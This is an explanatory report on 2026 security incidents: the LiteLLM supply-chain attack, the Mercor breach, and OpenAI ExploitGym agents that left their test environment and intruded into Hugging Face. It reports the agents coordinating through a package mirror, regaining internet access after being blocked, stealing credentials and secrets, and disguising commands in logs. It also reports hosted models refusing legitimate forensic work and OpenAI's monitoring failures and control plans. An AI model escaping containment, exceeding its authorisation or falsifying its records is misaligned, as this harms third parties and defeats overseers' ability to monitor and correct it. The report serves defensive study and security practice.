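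A security scanner has to read widely, so the poisoned Trivy's reads would not have looked strange in the logs. After stealing the credentials, it ran the real scan and produced normal output, so anyone watching LiteLLM's builds would have seen a security check finish as usual.

The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. The first, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC and ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 with an extra file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM.

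The malware gathered data including cloud credentials, database passwords and model keys, encrypted it, and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain the attackers had registered no more than a day earlier. It could also try to install a backdoor on every machine in a cluster, though Trend Micro knew of no confirmed case.

### The discovery at FutureSearch

*Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, records the discovery with unusual precision. FutureSearch engineer Callum McMahon was working on a laptop that morning.

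| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A plug-in in McMahon's code editor installs it |
| 11:07 | The malware tries to install a lasting backdoor but writes only an empty file |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces a reboot after about 11,000 processes overwhelm the laptop |
| 11:13 | McMahon starts to investigate with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant |
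| 11:40 | They find the malicious file |
| 11:58 | A fresh download shows that PyPI still offers the version, and McMahon emails PyPI |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |

The plug-in depended on LiteLLM and fetched the newest version without McMahon choosing to install it. The project McMahon had been working on used an older, safe version.

The 11,000 processes came from a bug in the malware. Its startup file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. That process ran the startup file too, which launched a third, and so on until the machine froze. Trend Micro judges that without this bug the theft could have continued for days or weeks.

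Claude Code was slow to suspect an attack. It first told McMahon that the strange commands were "not malware" and attributed them to a runaway loop in its own tools. It also reported no sign of a lasting backdoor, although the empty file was already on the disk, and then blamed an update to the code editor. These mistakes resemble those of the triage agents that treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened. McMahon kept asking, and a search of the installed packages eventually found the file. The assistant then explained the malware, checked the company's cluster for signs of spread and drafted the public warning, all within 22 minutes.

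Knowing about the malware did not immediately protect McMahon, who later reopened the editor and triggered the malicious package again.

Detection depended only partly on luck. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how researchers following the same attackers identified LiteLLM as the target from a clue, "+35k stars", presumably referring to its popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub. They might have exposed the attack without the bug, but probably later.

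The attackers also tried to slow the response. Soon after someone reported the problem on LiteLLM's public issue page, automated accounts flooded the discussion with comments. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the project owner's account, which the attackers had probably taken over, closed the report as "not planned".

### How long the packages were available

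LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeated this figure. Trend Micro says the period was about three hours. The best source is PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI received the complaints and removed the packages. It says that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and that the first complaint arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

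FutureSearch's record supports PyPI's timeline. Counted from the first upload at 10:39, that timeline puts the first complaint at 11:58, exactly when McMahon emailed PyPI. By then the packages had been available for 79 minutes, and anyone could still download them. On the same count, the quarantine would have begun at about 13:11.

A security team that searches its logs for only the first 40 minutes could miss later downloads. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, and if they came at an even rate, about 88,000 happened after that period. LiteLLM advises checking every installation up to 16:00.

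### Signals that monitoring could have used

The theft left several traces that a security operations centre could have found without a crash. Nobody appears to have surveyed which of these traces companies were collecting, so the last column of the table below is a judgement based on common practice.

| Signal | What happened in March | Would a typical security team have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| A package with no matching public release | PyPI offered 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, but GitHub had no release with either number | Rarely |
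| A new Python startup file | Version 1.82.8 added one called litellm_init.pth | Often recorded, but seldom covered by a rule |
| One process reading many secrets | It read login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets together | Sometimes, since many centres log programs started but not every file read |
| A new outbound destination | Machines contacted models.litellm.cloud for the first time | Usually logged, but seldom enough to raise an alert |
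| Runaway processes | Servers ran out of memory and crashed | Usually, but the records went to engineers |

The reads were probably the best evidence. Few legitimate programs need a user's login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets at once, so a rule that flags a program reading all three should raise few false alarms on a laptop. On a build machine, the rule would need an exception for security scanners, and that exception would have covered Trivy.

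The malware's outbound connection was easier to record but harder to identify as malicious, because a domain with "litellm" in its name looks ordinary on a machine running LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attackers also made the traffic resemble routine telemetry. A network that allows connections only to listed addresses, as OpenAI's research environment did in 2024, would have blocked the connection. But when sending failed, the malware tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there, and many software companies have to allow connections to GitHub.

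Even a good alert would probably have come too late to stop the theft, because copying a few keys takes seconds. The company could still have used it to revoke the keys. Delaying new package versions would have prevented the theft. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the past three days. It estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. An AI developer could apply the delay once, on its internal package mirrors, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

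A second attack in the autumn showed a limit of comparing packages with public releases. LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, despite the stronger controls it had added after March. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have exposed the malicious version. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) attributes the attack to an administrative key that staff had accidentally published in May. They deleted the file containing the key within about three hours but never revoked the key. An attacker first used it on 10 October, so LiteLLM had 11 days to notice. No source links this attack to the one in March.

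### Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and grade training data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. In June, Mercor told its experts in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the incident had affected personal information.

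The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed much more, saying it had taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the claimed total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about these claims. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though researchers believe it was working with TeamPCP.

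AI developers worried most about their training methods. Instructions to Mercor's experts could reveal how a developer selects data and what it rewards in an answer. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources cited in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether its proprietary training data had leaked, and said the breach did not affect its users' data.

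Mercor (2026) later gave a more reassuring account, saying that the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It added that all the leading AI developers had since increased their work with the company. If that includes Meta, the pause had ended by late June. Mercor has an obvious interest in saying this, but its customers could contradict it if it were false.

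teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* quotes Mercor as saying that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. A lawsuit puts the number of people exposed at more than 40,000. The two statements are compatible, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

A developer's security operations centre could have done little to detect this, because the developer's logs would not record an intruder copying files from Mercor's storage. The developer could monitor that activity only if the supplier shared its security records, which few suppliers are likely to do for several competing customers. If the work stays on the developer's own platform, the supplier holds less data to steal and the developer's logs record more of the activity.

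### Stolen data and altered data

All the confirmed harm at Mercor came from theft. No public account reports that anyone changed the training data, and Trend Micro found nothing in the malware designed to poison a model. The attackers wanted things they could sell or use for extortion, and secretly altering data would not have earned them money quickly.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that the data was left unaltered. Stolen credentials often let attackers change data as well as read it, and the malware's backdoor could download and run other programs. Mercor's assurances address who might have seen the data but not whether it is still correct.

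A customer could check data delivered before 24 March for tampering by comparing its own copy with Mercor's, or by checking both against a signed manifest if one existed. Data that experts produced while the intruder had access is harder to check because no earlier copy exists. The customer would need Mercor's records of who edited each item, and would have to trust that the intruder had not changed those records too.

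### Estimates of the damage, and two arrests

In August 2026 two security companies published analyses of the stolen files. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* describes an archive of 433,909 files and links 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News (2026) stresses that this is "not a victim count". A file in the archive suggests that a company's secrets were exposed, but does not show that anyone used them.

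Some reports overstated the figures. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* misreported 434,000 files as 434,000 affected software pipelines.

LiteLLM was also responsible for less of the total than the headlines suggested. SOCRadar checked the dates in records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on 24 March. The data collection began on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published a poisoned version of Trivy, a security scanner. Some of those organisations may also have installed the malicious LiteLLM later, but most were first exposed through Trivy.

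GitGuardian points out that many files contain working passwords but no email address, company domain or machine name. Nobody can warn the passwords' owners, who will learn of the theft only if their own monitoring detects it. Decoy credentials, which work like decoy weights files, could alert them. The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack.

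On 26 August Australian police arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, in a joint operation with the FBI. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that the charges against the younger man include supplying data for computer offences and dealing with the proceeds of crime. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* quotes an FBI official as saying that the group's code "potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations worldwide", a lower and vaguer figure than the security companies'. Despite the arrests, anyone with a copy of a stolen key can still use it unless its owner has revoked it.

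## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems through its dataset-processing pipeline. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. At first, Hugging Face couldn't identify the intruder from its telemetry, and OpenAI had telemetry from its models but didn't know where they had gone. The companies linked the intrusion to the models on 20 July, a week after it ended.

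Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models as the cause on 21 July. Hugging Face gave a fuller account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dated 27 July, and OpenAI did so in a technical report published on 26 August. These accounts correct several details in the early statements and press reports.

### Detection over a weekend

The agents first obtained credentials from one of Hugging Face's processing workers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI. They ran their first command on a worker at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary, which puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The intrusion therefore lasted almost 58 hours, and the agents had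 wide control for more than half of it.

The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of the July timeline.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between clusters |
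| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

Hugging Face's first warning of the intrusion came from AI triage. The company's software looks for anomalies in security telemetry, and language models then try to separate signs of a real attack from the daily noise. Hugging Face says that correlating several such signals revealed the intrusion. Risk-based alerting also relies on correlating signals.

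In the company's later and less flattering account, as summarised by noze, several layers of monitoring, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not rated as severe as they should have been. Nobody put the signals together while the attack was running. In *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, knightmare (2026) adds that the tools linked some of the signals but the alert never reached the on-call engineer. The post is a secondary source, but its version fits what Hugging Face did next.

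After the intrusion, the company changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The two accounts are compatible if the AI triage connected the signals, but too late or at too low a priority. The July disclosure does not give the hour of detection, so 58 hours is an upper limit on how long detection took.

On Saturday the agents acted every 11 seconds on average, so an alert that waits until Monday morning is nearly useless against them. Faster paging solves only part of the problem, because something still has to mark the alert as severe. The agents made this harder by sending commands and results through well-known public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. A rule that flags connections to disreputable addresses would have missed that traffic.

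### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Once Hugging Face had cut off the intruder's network access, it still had to find out which credentials the agents had taken and what they had read or changed. Its best evidence was a set of logs from an external machine that the agents had used as a base, which the security team recovered while ending the intrusion. The team matched these logs with Hugging Face's own records from the processing workers and other systems.

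The resulting list contained about 17,600 actions in 6,280 groups. At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours to read it, or nearly 37 eight-hour shifts. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions had failed. However, an analyst could not know in advance which ones to skip.

Hugging Face ran AI agents over the whole log instead. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, traces such as addresses and file names that can show whether an intruder has been on a machine. According to Hugging Face, this took hours rather than the days such work usually takes. It published no error rate, so there is less evidence for the agents' accuracy than for their speed.

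The agents' messages were also hard to read because the agents had split many of them into pieces, then compressed and encrypted them. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and applying the intruder's own key revealed four times as many. A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about, so any that a search misses may still work after the company has declared the incident over.

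Much of this reconstruction depended on recovering the intruder's logs, which a security team can rarely expect to do. A more careful attacker would delete them or keep them somewhere out of reach. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. In its first disclosure, the company described "tens of thousands" of automated actions. That figure may have been loose, or it may have included actions that left no record.

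### Why hosted models refused the work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' machines. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and malicious programs. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

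A responder who asks a model to decode a malicious program and list the passwords it collected sends much the same text as a criminal who has obtained someone else's stolen data, so the filters may be unable to distinguish them by the text alone. GPT-5 had stopped on some investigations in SIABench for similar reasons, but those refusals only lowered a test score. During an incident, a refusal delays the discovery of credentials that an intruder may still be able to use.

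The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure, where no outside provider could block the company's requests. An open-weight model may also refuse a request, but GLM-5.2 complied. Hugging Face used it to decode the agents' messages and build a tool for examining the traces. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and any working credentials inside the company.

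Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. That is sensible, although a small company may not own enough processors to run one. Providers could verify security teams in advance and relax the filters for them, but the teams would still have to send sensitive evidence to another company. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers.

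In July, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, and suggested either a hosted model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI later ruled out both, explaining that the attacking models were its own and that it had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The defenders were therefore using more restricted models than the attacker, though no criminal was involved.

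### Checking for altered models and datasets

Many developers train on data or build on models downloaded from Hugging Face, so an intruder who changed those files could harm companies without attacking them directly. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face said it had "verified" that its published packages and container images (the files from which its services start) were clean. It made a weaker claim about public models, datasets and hosted applications, saying that it had found "no evidence" of tampering.

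noze reports that the published packages and images matched their expected hashes. If Hugging Face stored those expected hashes where the intruder couldn't change them, the match is very good evidence that the files are the ones it approved. Hugging Face also reviewed its source code for unauthorised changes and found that the agents had read one internal database but never written to it.

A hash describes a file at the moment someone computes it, so it cannot reveal a change that an intruder has already reversed. According to OpenAI, agents modified source code in a private repository on 13 July, proposed a change and triggered the repository's automated tests. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted before the change reached any release. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches, but that finding presumably covers only what remained afterwards.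 Investigators can look for temporary changes in activity logs.

Hashes are also less useful when the intruder has a genuine account. The agents had found 14 user credentials exposed in a public dataset, and the accounts could write to the platform. A file changed through one of these accounts would look like an ordinary update by the account owner, and a hash computed after the change would match. The better check is to list every write made with an exposed credential and ask the account owner to confirm it.

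The agents used some public datasets to carry commands and store stolen data. Hugging Face says of its customers' content that the agents accessed five datasets, apparently connected with the evaluation, and affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. A developer who downloaded a model that weekend can compare it with a copy from before 11 July to check independently whether it was changed.

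OpenAI reports that its agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hashes cannot detect this kind of copying, just as they cannot detect the copying of stolen weights. Hugging Face used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying of the internal database. Such records can rule out a large transfer, but a password is small enough to be sent out over almost any connection.

### Warnings at OpenAI

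OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the intrusion. Its August report describes one observation by staff and three alerts.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a package mirror, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for network services that machines offer | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
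| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after the package mirror failed | Responders found the mirror compromised, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Responders investigated and began stopping the evaluation |

The package mirror was meant to supply software to the agents without giving them direct internet access. Agents began leaving one another notes there on 12 May, when one asked for a missing file. OpenAI reconstructed most of those early events later, but a team had seen some of this activity by the end of May.

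On 27 June the responders linked the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the mirror as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. The timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, does not include this alert.

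The 5 July alert led to more action. Late the previous day, heavy use by the agents had made the mirror unavailable. Responders found an account and plug-ins that nobody had authorised, which showed that the agents had gained administrator control. The responders preserved the evidence, revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the mirror's developer. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

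OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when they were deciding whether the evaluations could safely resume. But one team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it again in June.

The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, almost six days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

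OpenAI still didn't know about the connection with Hugging Face. On 17 July it had contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, the two companies could have found the connection three days earlier by comparing indicators of compromise.

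### Missing signals and misjudged ones

OpenAI monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, mainly when staff used the models for coding, and much less during training and evaluation. An agent could therefore write out a plan to leave its test environment without any monitor checking the transcript. OpenAI's decision to add host sensors and a common monitoring baseline suggests that its telemetry from research machines had also been uneven.

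Until early July, many workloads shared a single credential for the package mirror, which must have made it harder to tell from the mirror's own records which agent had done what. DIDS tried to solve the reverse form of this problem in 1991 by following one person across several account names.

OpenAI also describes no alerts between 7 July, when evaluations resumed, and the alert of 19 July, although the agents were active throughout the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 9 July the network blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The report mentions no alert from this, and the same agent later found another route to the internet.

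People saw the signals from May, 27 June and 5 July, unlike the others. In June, the responders correctly identified the source and much of the method but misjudged the danger. This was probably because ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so a port sweep from one of its runs looks like a benign trigger (a correct alert with an innocent explanation). But the evaluation explained only why the agents were attacking something, and did not authorise them to attack the company's network.

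In July the responders recognised a serious compromise and treated it as a flaw to repair. The repair closed one route, but the same kind of agents returned with the same incentive to look for another. Few companies would let a human intruder back onto the network two days later just because they had fixed the first flaw.

More sensors would not have corrected these judgements. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. Halting all such evaluations and then investigating the message board would have had a better chance of preventing it.

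All three alerts came on weekends, the second on US Independence Day weekend. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected its decisions, but its on-call responders investigated each time. Its problem was therefore somewhat different from Hugging Face's, where the signals' priority was apparently too low for anyone to be called in.

The security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was more a failure of security operations than a demonstration of AI capability. On this view, OpenAI should have assumed that the test environment would eventually fail and prepared monitoring for when it did. The dated warnings strongly support this criticism. The argument is less convincing as a reason to play down the models' abilities, because the agents also found previously unknown flaws and coordinated at a speed few human groups could match.

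### OpenAI's explanation and plan

OpenAI blames the models' behaviour on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, training that rewarded persistence, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A monitoring team could therefore watch agents more closely when they are stuck on tasks that may have no solution.

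OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals, but says this is easier to see in hindsight. It says new kinds of agent behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That is a plausible explanation for what happened in June, when the same activity could look like a cheating model to a researcher and an approved test to a security analyst.

The monitoring plan starts with the chain of thought. OpenAI uses other models to check a model's reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round security controls. It has extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its leading models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

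The new rule for responders may matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

The rule will waste staff time and sometimes interrupt legitimate training if the monitor raises many false alarms. If it checks a million agent runs a week and wrongly pages staff about one in 10,000, they would receive 100 false pages a week. At up to 30 minutes each, these could take up to 50 hours. Staff under that pressure may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, as analysts in ordinary security operations centres do.

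OpenAI says its current monitor would have detected the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It gives no false-positive rate, and it had improved its searches for this type of behaviour after learning what to look for. Even if the claim is right, paging the team earlier would have helped only if the responders had acted on it, and the alert of 27 June had already come two weeks before the breach.

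The plan also covers infrastructure. OpenAI is adding sensors to detect when a program gains unexpected privileges, decoys that no legitimate job should touch, and automated probes that test whether security controls still work. It is developing a way to find and stop all evaluations of a given type, and systems that could end them if paged staff don't respond.

For incident response, OpenAI is writing a protocol that defines which model behaviours require escalation. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of them, so a message board like the one in May should no longer be known to only one team. The protocol will also name the teams that must take part and who may pause an evaluation, isolate a system or approve its return. The decision to approve a system's return was crucial on 7 July. Much of this was still under development when OpenAI published the plan, so the report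 is better evidence of what the company intended than of how well the plan works.

### Reading very large agent logs with AI

Both companies relied on AI to read records that people could not get through in time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the difficulties most clearly. METR evaluates AI models and their risks. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

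The team had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". It used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access during the investigation, or about $300 per transcript, although that access also covered experiments and reading the messages.

Some of the errors came from using AI to sort messages by purpose. The AI was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the evaluation's scoring from attempts to alter logs, so the researchers merged those two categories. A chart built from such labels can show a broad shift in activity, but small differences between categories may be meaningless.

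The researchers made other mistakes because they lacked context. They at first took a recurring term in the messages for a phase of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. An AI reader with the same transcripts could easily repeat a misreading like this across hundreds of summaries, and the agreement among the summaries would make it look well supported.

A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the records, and some entries were false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made it appear that it ran a different command from the real one, though only on a small scale. Even a perfect reader would be misled by such an entry unless it could compare the entry with another record, such as network traffic.

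OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's figure unless the two organisations mean different records or different attempts. Hugging Face was better placed to detect false entries where it could compare the agents' logs with its own, because the two sets would probably conflict.

AI readings of this kind are most useful for finding specific evidence. If an agent reports that a message contains a stolen password, a person can open the message and check. A count across thousands of transcripts deserves less trust unless someone has measured the AI's errors on a sample. A finding that nothing happened is weaker still, for the same reasons that a triage agent's empty search is weak evidence.

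Sampling also has limits. The team examined 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. This suggests a share of 30%, but with so small a sample, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, even if the team read every transcript correctly.

This investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The main evidence for the dates of the missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's own account, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and had little reason to invent evidence against itself.

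## How much AI analysts may do alone, as of late 2026

At Hugging Face and OpenAI, AI tools read logs and raised alerts, but people decided what to shut down. By late 2026 security officials and companies disagreed about whether people should keep making those decisions. An AI analyst with more authority could, rightly or wrongly, close cases, revoke access or stop a training job within seconds of an alert.

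### Speed or approval

The British government has the most ambitious plan for letting AI act. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wants to build a national defence system called Cyber Shield, in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" ones would defend against attacks. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC reasons that attackers with AI can already cut the search for targets and weaknesses from weeks to minutes, leaving defenders less time to respond.

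Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* quotes GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, on the need for "machine-speed cyber defence". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, imagines agents that contain breaches without necessarily needing a person, within limits that owners or regulators set. Elastic also says defenders need autonomous agents to keep pace, but it has a commercial interest because it sells a SIEM and AI agents to go with it.

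The Hugging Face intrusion supports this view. The intruding agents took one action every 11 seconds, so they could have taken about 55 more in the ten minutes a responder might spend approving a block.

One argument for letting AI analysts act alone is that often nobody would have looked at the alert anyway. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. An AI that wrongly closes a few of those may still be better than no review.

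Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, made the best case for requiring human approval in September 2026. He argues that attackers can use AI more freely because they have a clear measure of success, which is whether the exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked, and they act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

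That argument is strongest for patches and configuration changes, whose side effects are hard to predict. It is weaker for suspending a single key, because anyone who legitimately needs the key will probably complain soon, and the centre can then restore access. Chismon and Haigh, who both work for the NCSC, may also disagree less than it seems, because Haigh describes what the agency hopes to build and Chismon describes what defenders can rely on now. The Record notes that fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not yet exist, and the Cyber Shield plan has no timetable.

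### More alerts and faster attacks

Companies' own use of AI is adding to the alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) examined about 16.9 million alerts and found that AI tools and agents had triggered about 73,000 (0.43%). Such alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026, doubling roughly every six weeks.

Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. Coding agents cause much of the noise because their normal work involves opening command shells, reading stored credentials and downloading packages, which intruders also do.

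The figures appear to come from a security vendor's customers, and the article gives 685% as the growth in both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts. Both can be right only if the total number of alerts stayed about the same. The growth also starts from a very low level, and even if the 0.43% share grew by another 685%, AI-related alerts would make up only about 3.4% of the total. The share is probably already higher at an AI developer, where many employees run coding agents all day.

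The NCSC's warnings concern attackers. In September, officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly found vulnerabilities. On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks, originally made for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

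The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier.

Attackers' speed is a reason to let AI block them. A company that only needs help with the large number of harmless alerts can let AI close cases without also letting it stop jobs.

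### Four degrees of autonomy

| What the AI may do | What people do | Typical mistake | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a verdict | Decide every case | Leads an analyst to the wrong verdict | The analyst, if they check the evidence |
| Close cases above a confidence level | Handle the rest and check a sample | Dismisses a real attack | Possibly nobody |
| Take reversible containment steps | Receive a notice and undo mistakes | Blocks legitimate work | Whoever was doing the work |
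| Act freely | Review afterwards, if at all | Any of these, on many systems at once | Staff, perhaps after the damage |

The NCSC's interim guidance on AI agents, from August 2026, makes similar distinctions. Turner explains its three terms in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. When the human is "out of the loop", the agent works without review. Supervision from "on the loop" gets harder as agents speed up. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning from the NCSC and its allies that people may struggle to spot problems when agents act faster than anyone can review.

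Companies that let AI close cases before they let it block anything are accepting mistakes that are harder to find. Closing a case seems the mildest of these powers because it changes nothing on the network, but a case closed by mistake can stay closed for good. A mistaken block is noticed sooner because the affected engineer will complain within minutes.

Security teams automated containment before they had AI analysts. A SOAR playbook takes the same step whenever its condition holds, so engineers can test it in advance. An AI analyst chooses among steps, which makes it more useful in an unfamiliar attack but harder to test.

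Chismon proposes judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suspending one account's session for ten minutes is low-risk on all five, unless the account runs something important. Deleting the account is riskier because restoring it may be slow. Revoking a key that 200 programs share is reversible in principle, but every program would need a new key. By these tests, a centre should grant authority for particular actions on particular systems rather than one level of autonomy for the whole AI.

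Elastic gives its AI more authority for some tasks than for others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that when Elastic's AI finds a gap in detection, it drafts a new rule, which a person must approve. But when someone discloses a vulnerable driver, a low-level program that attackers can abuse, Elastic automatically generates and deploys a rule to detect it.

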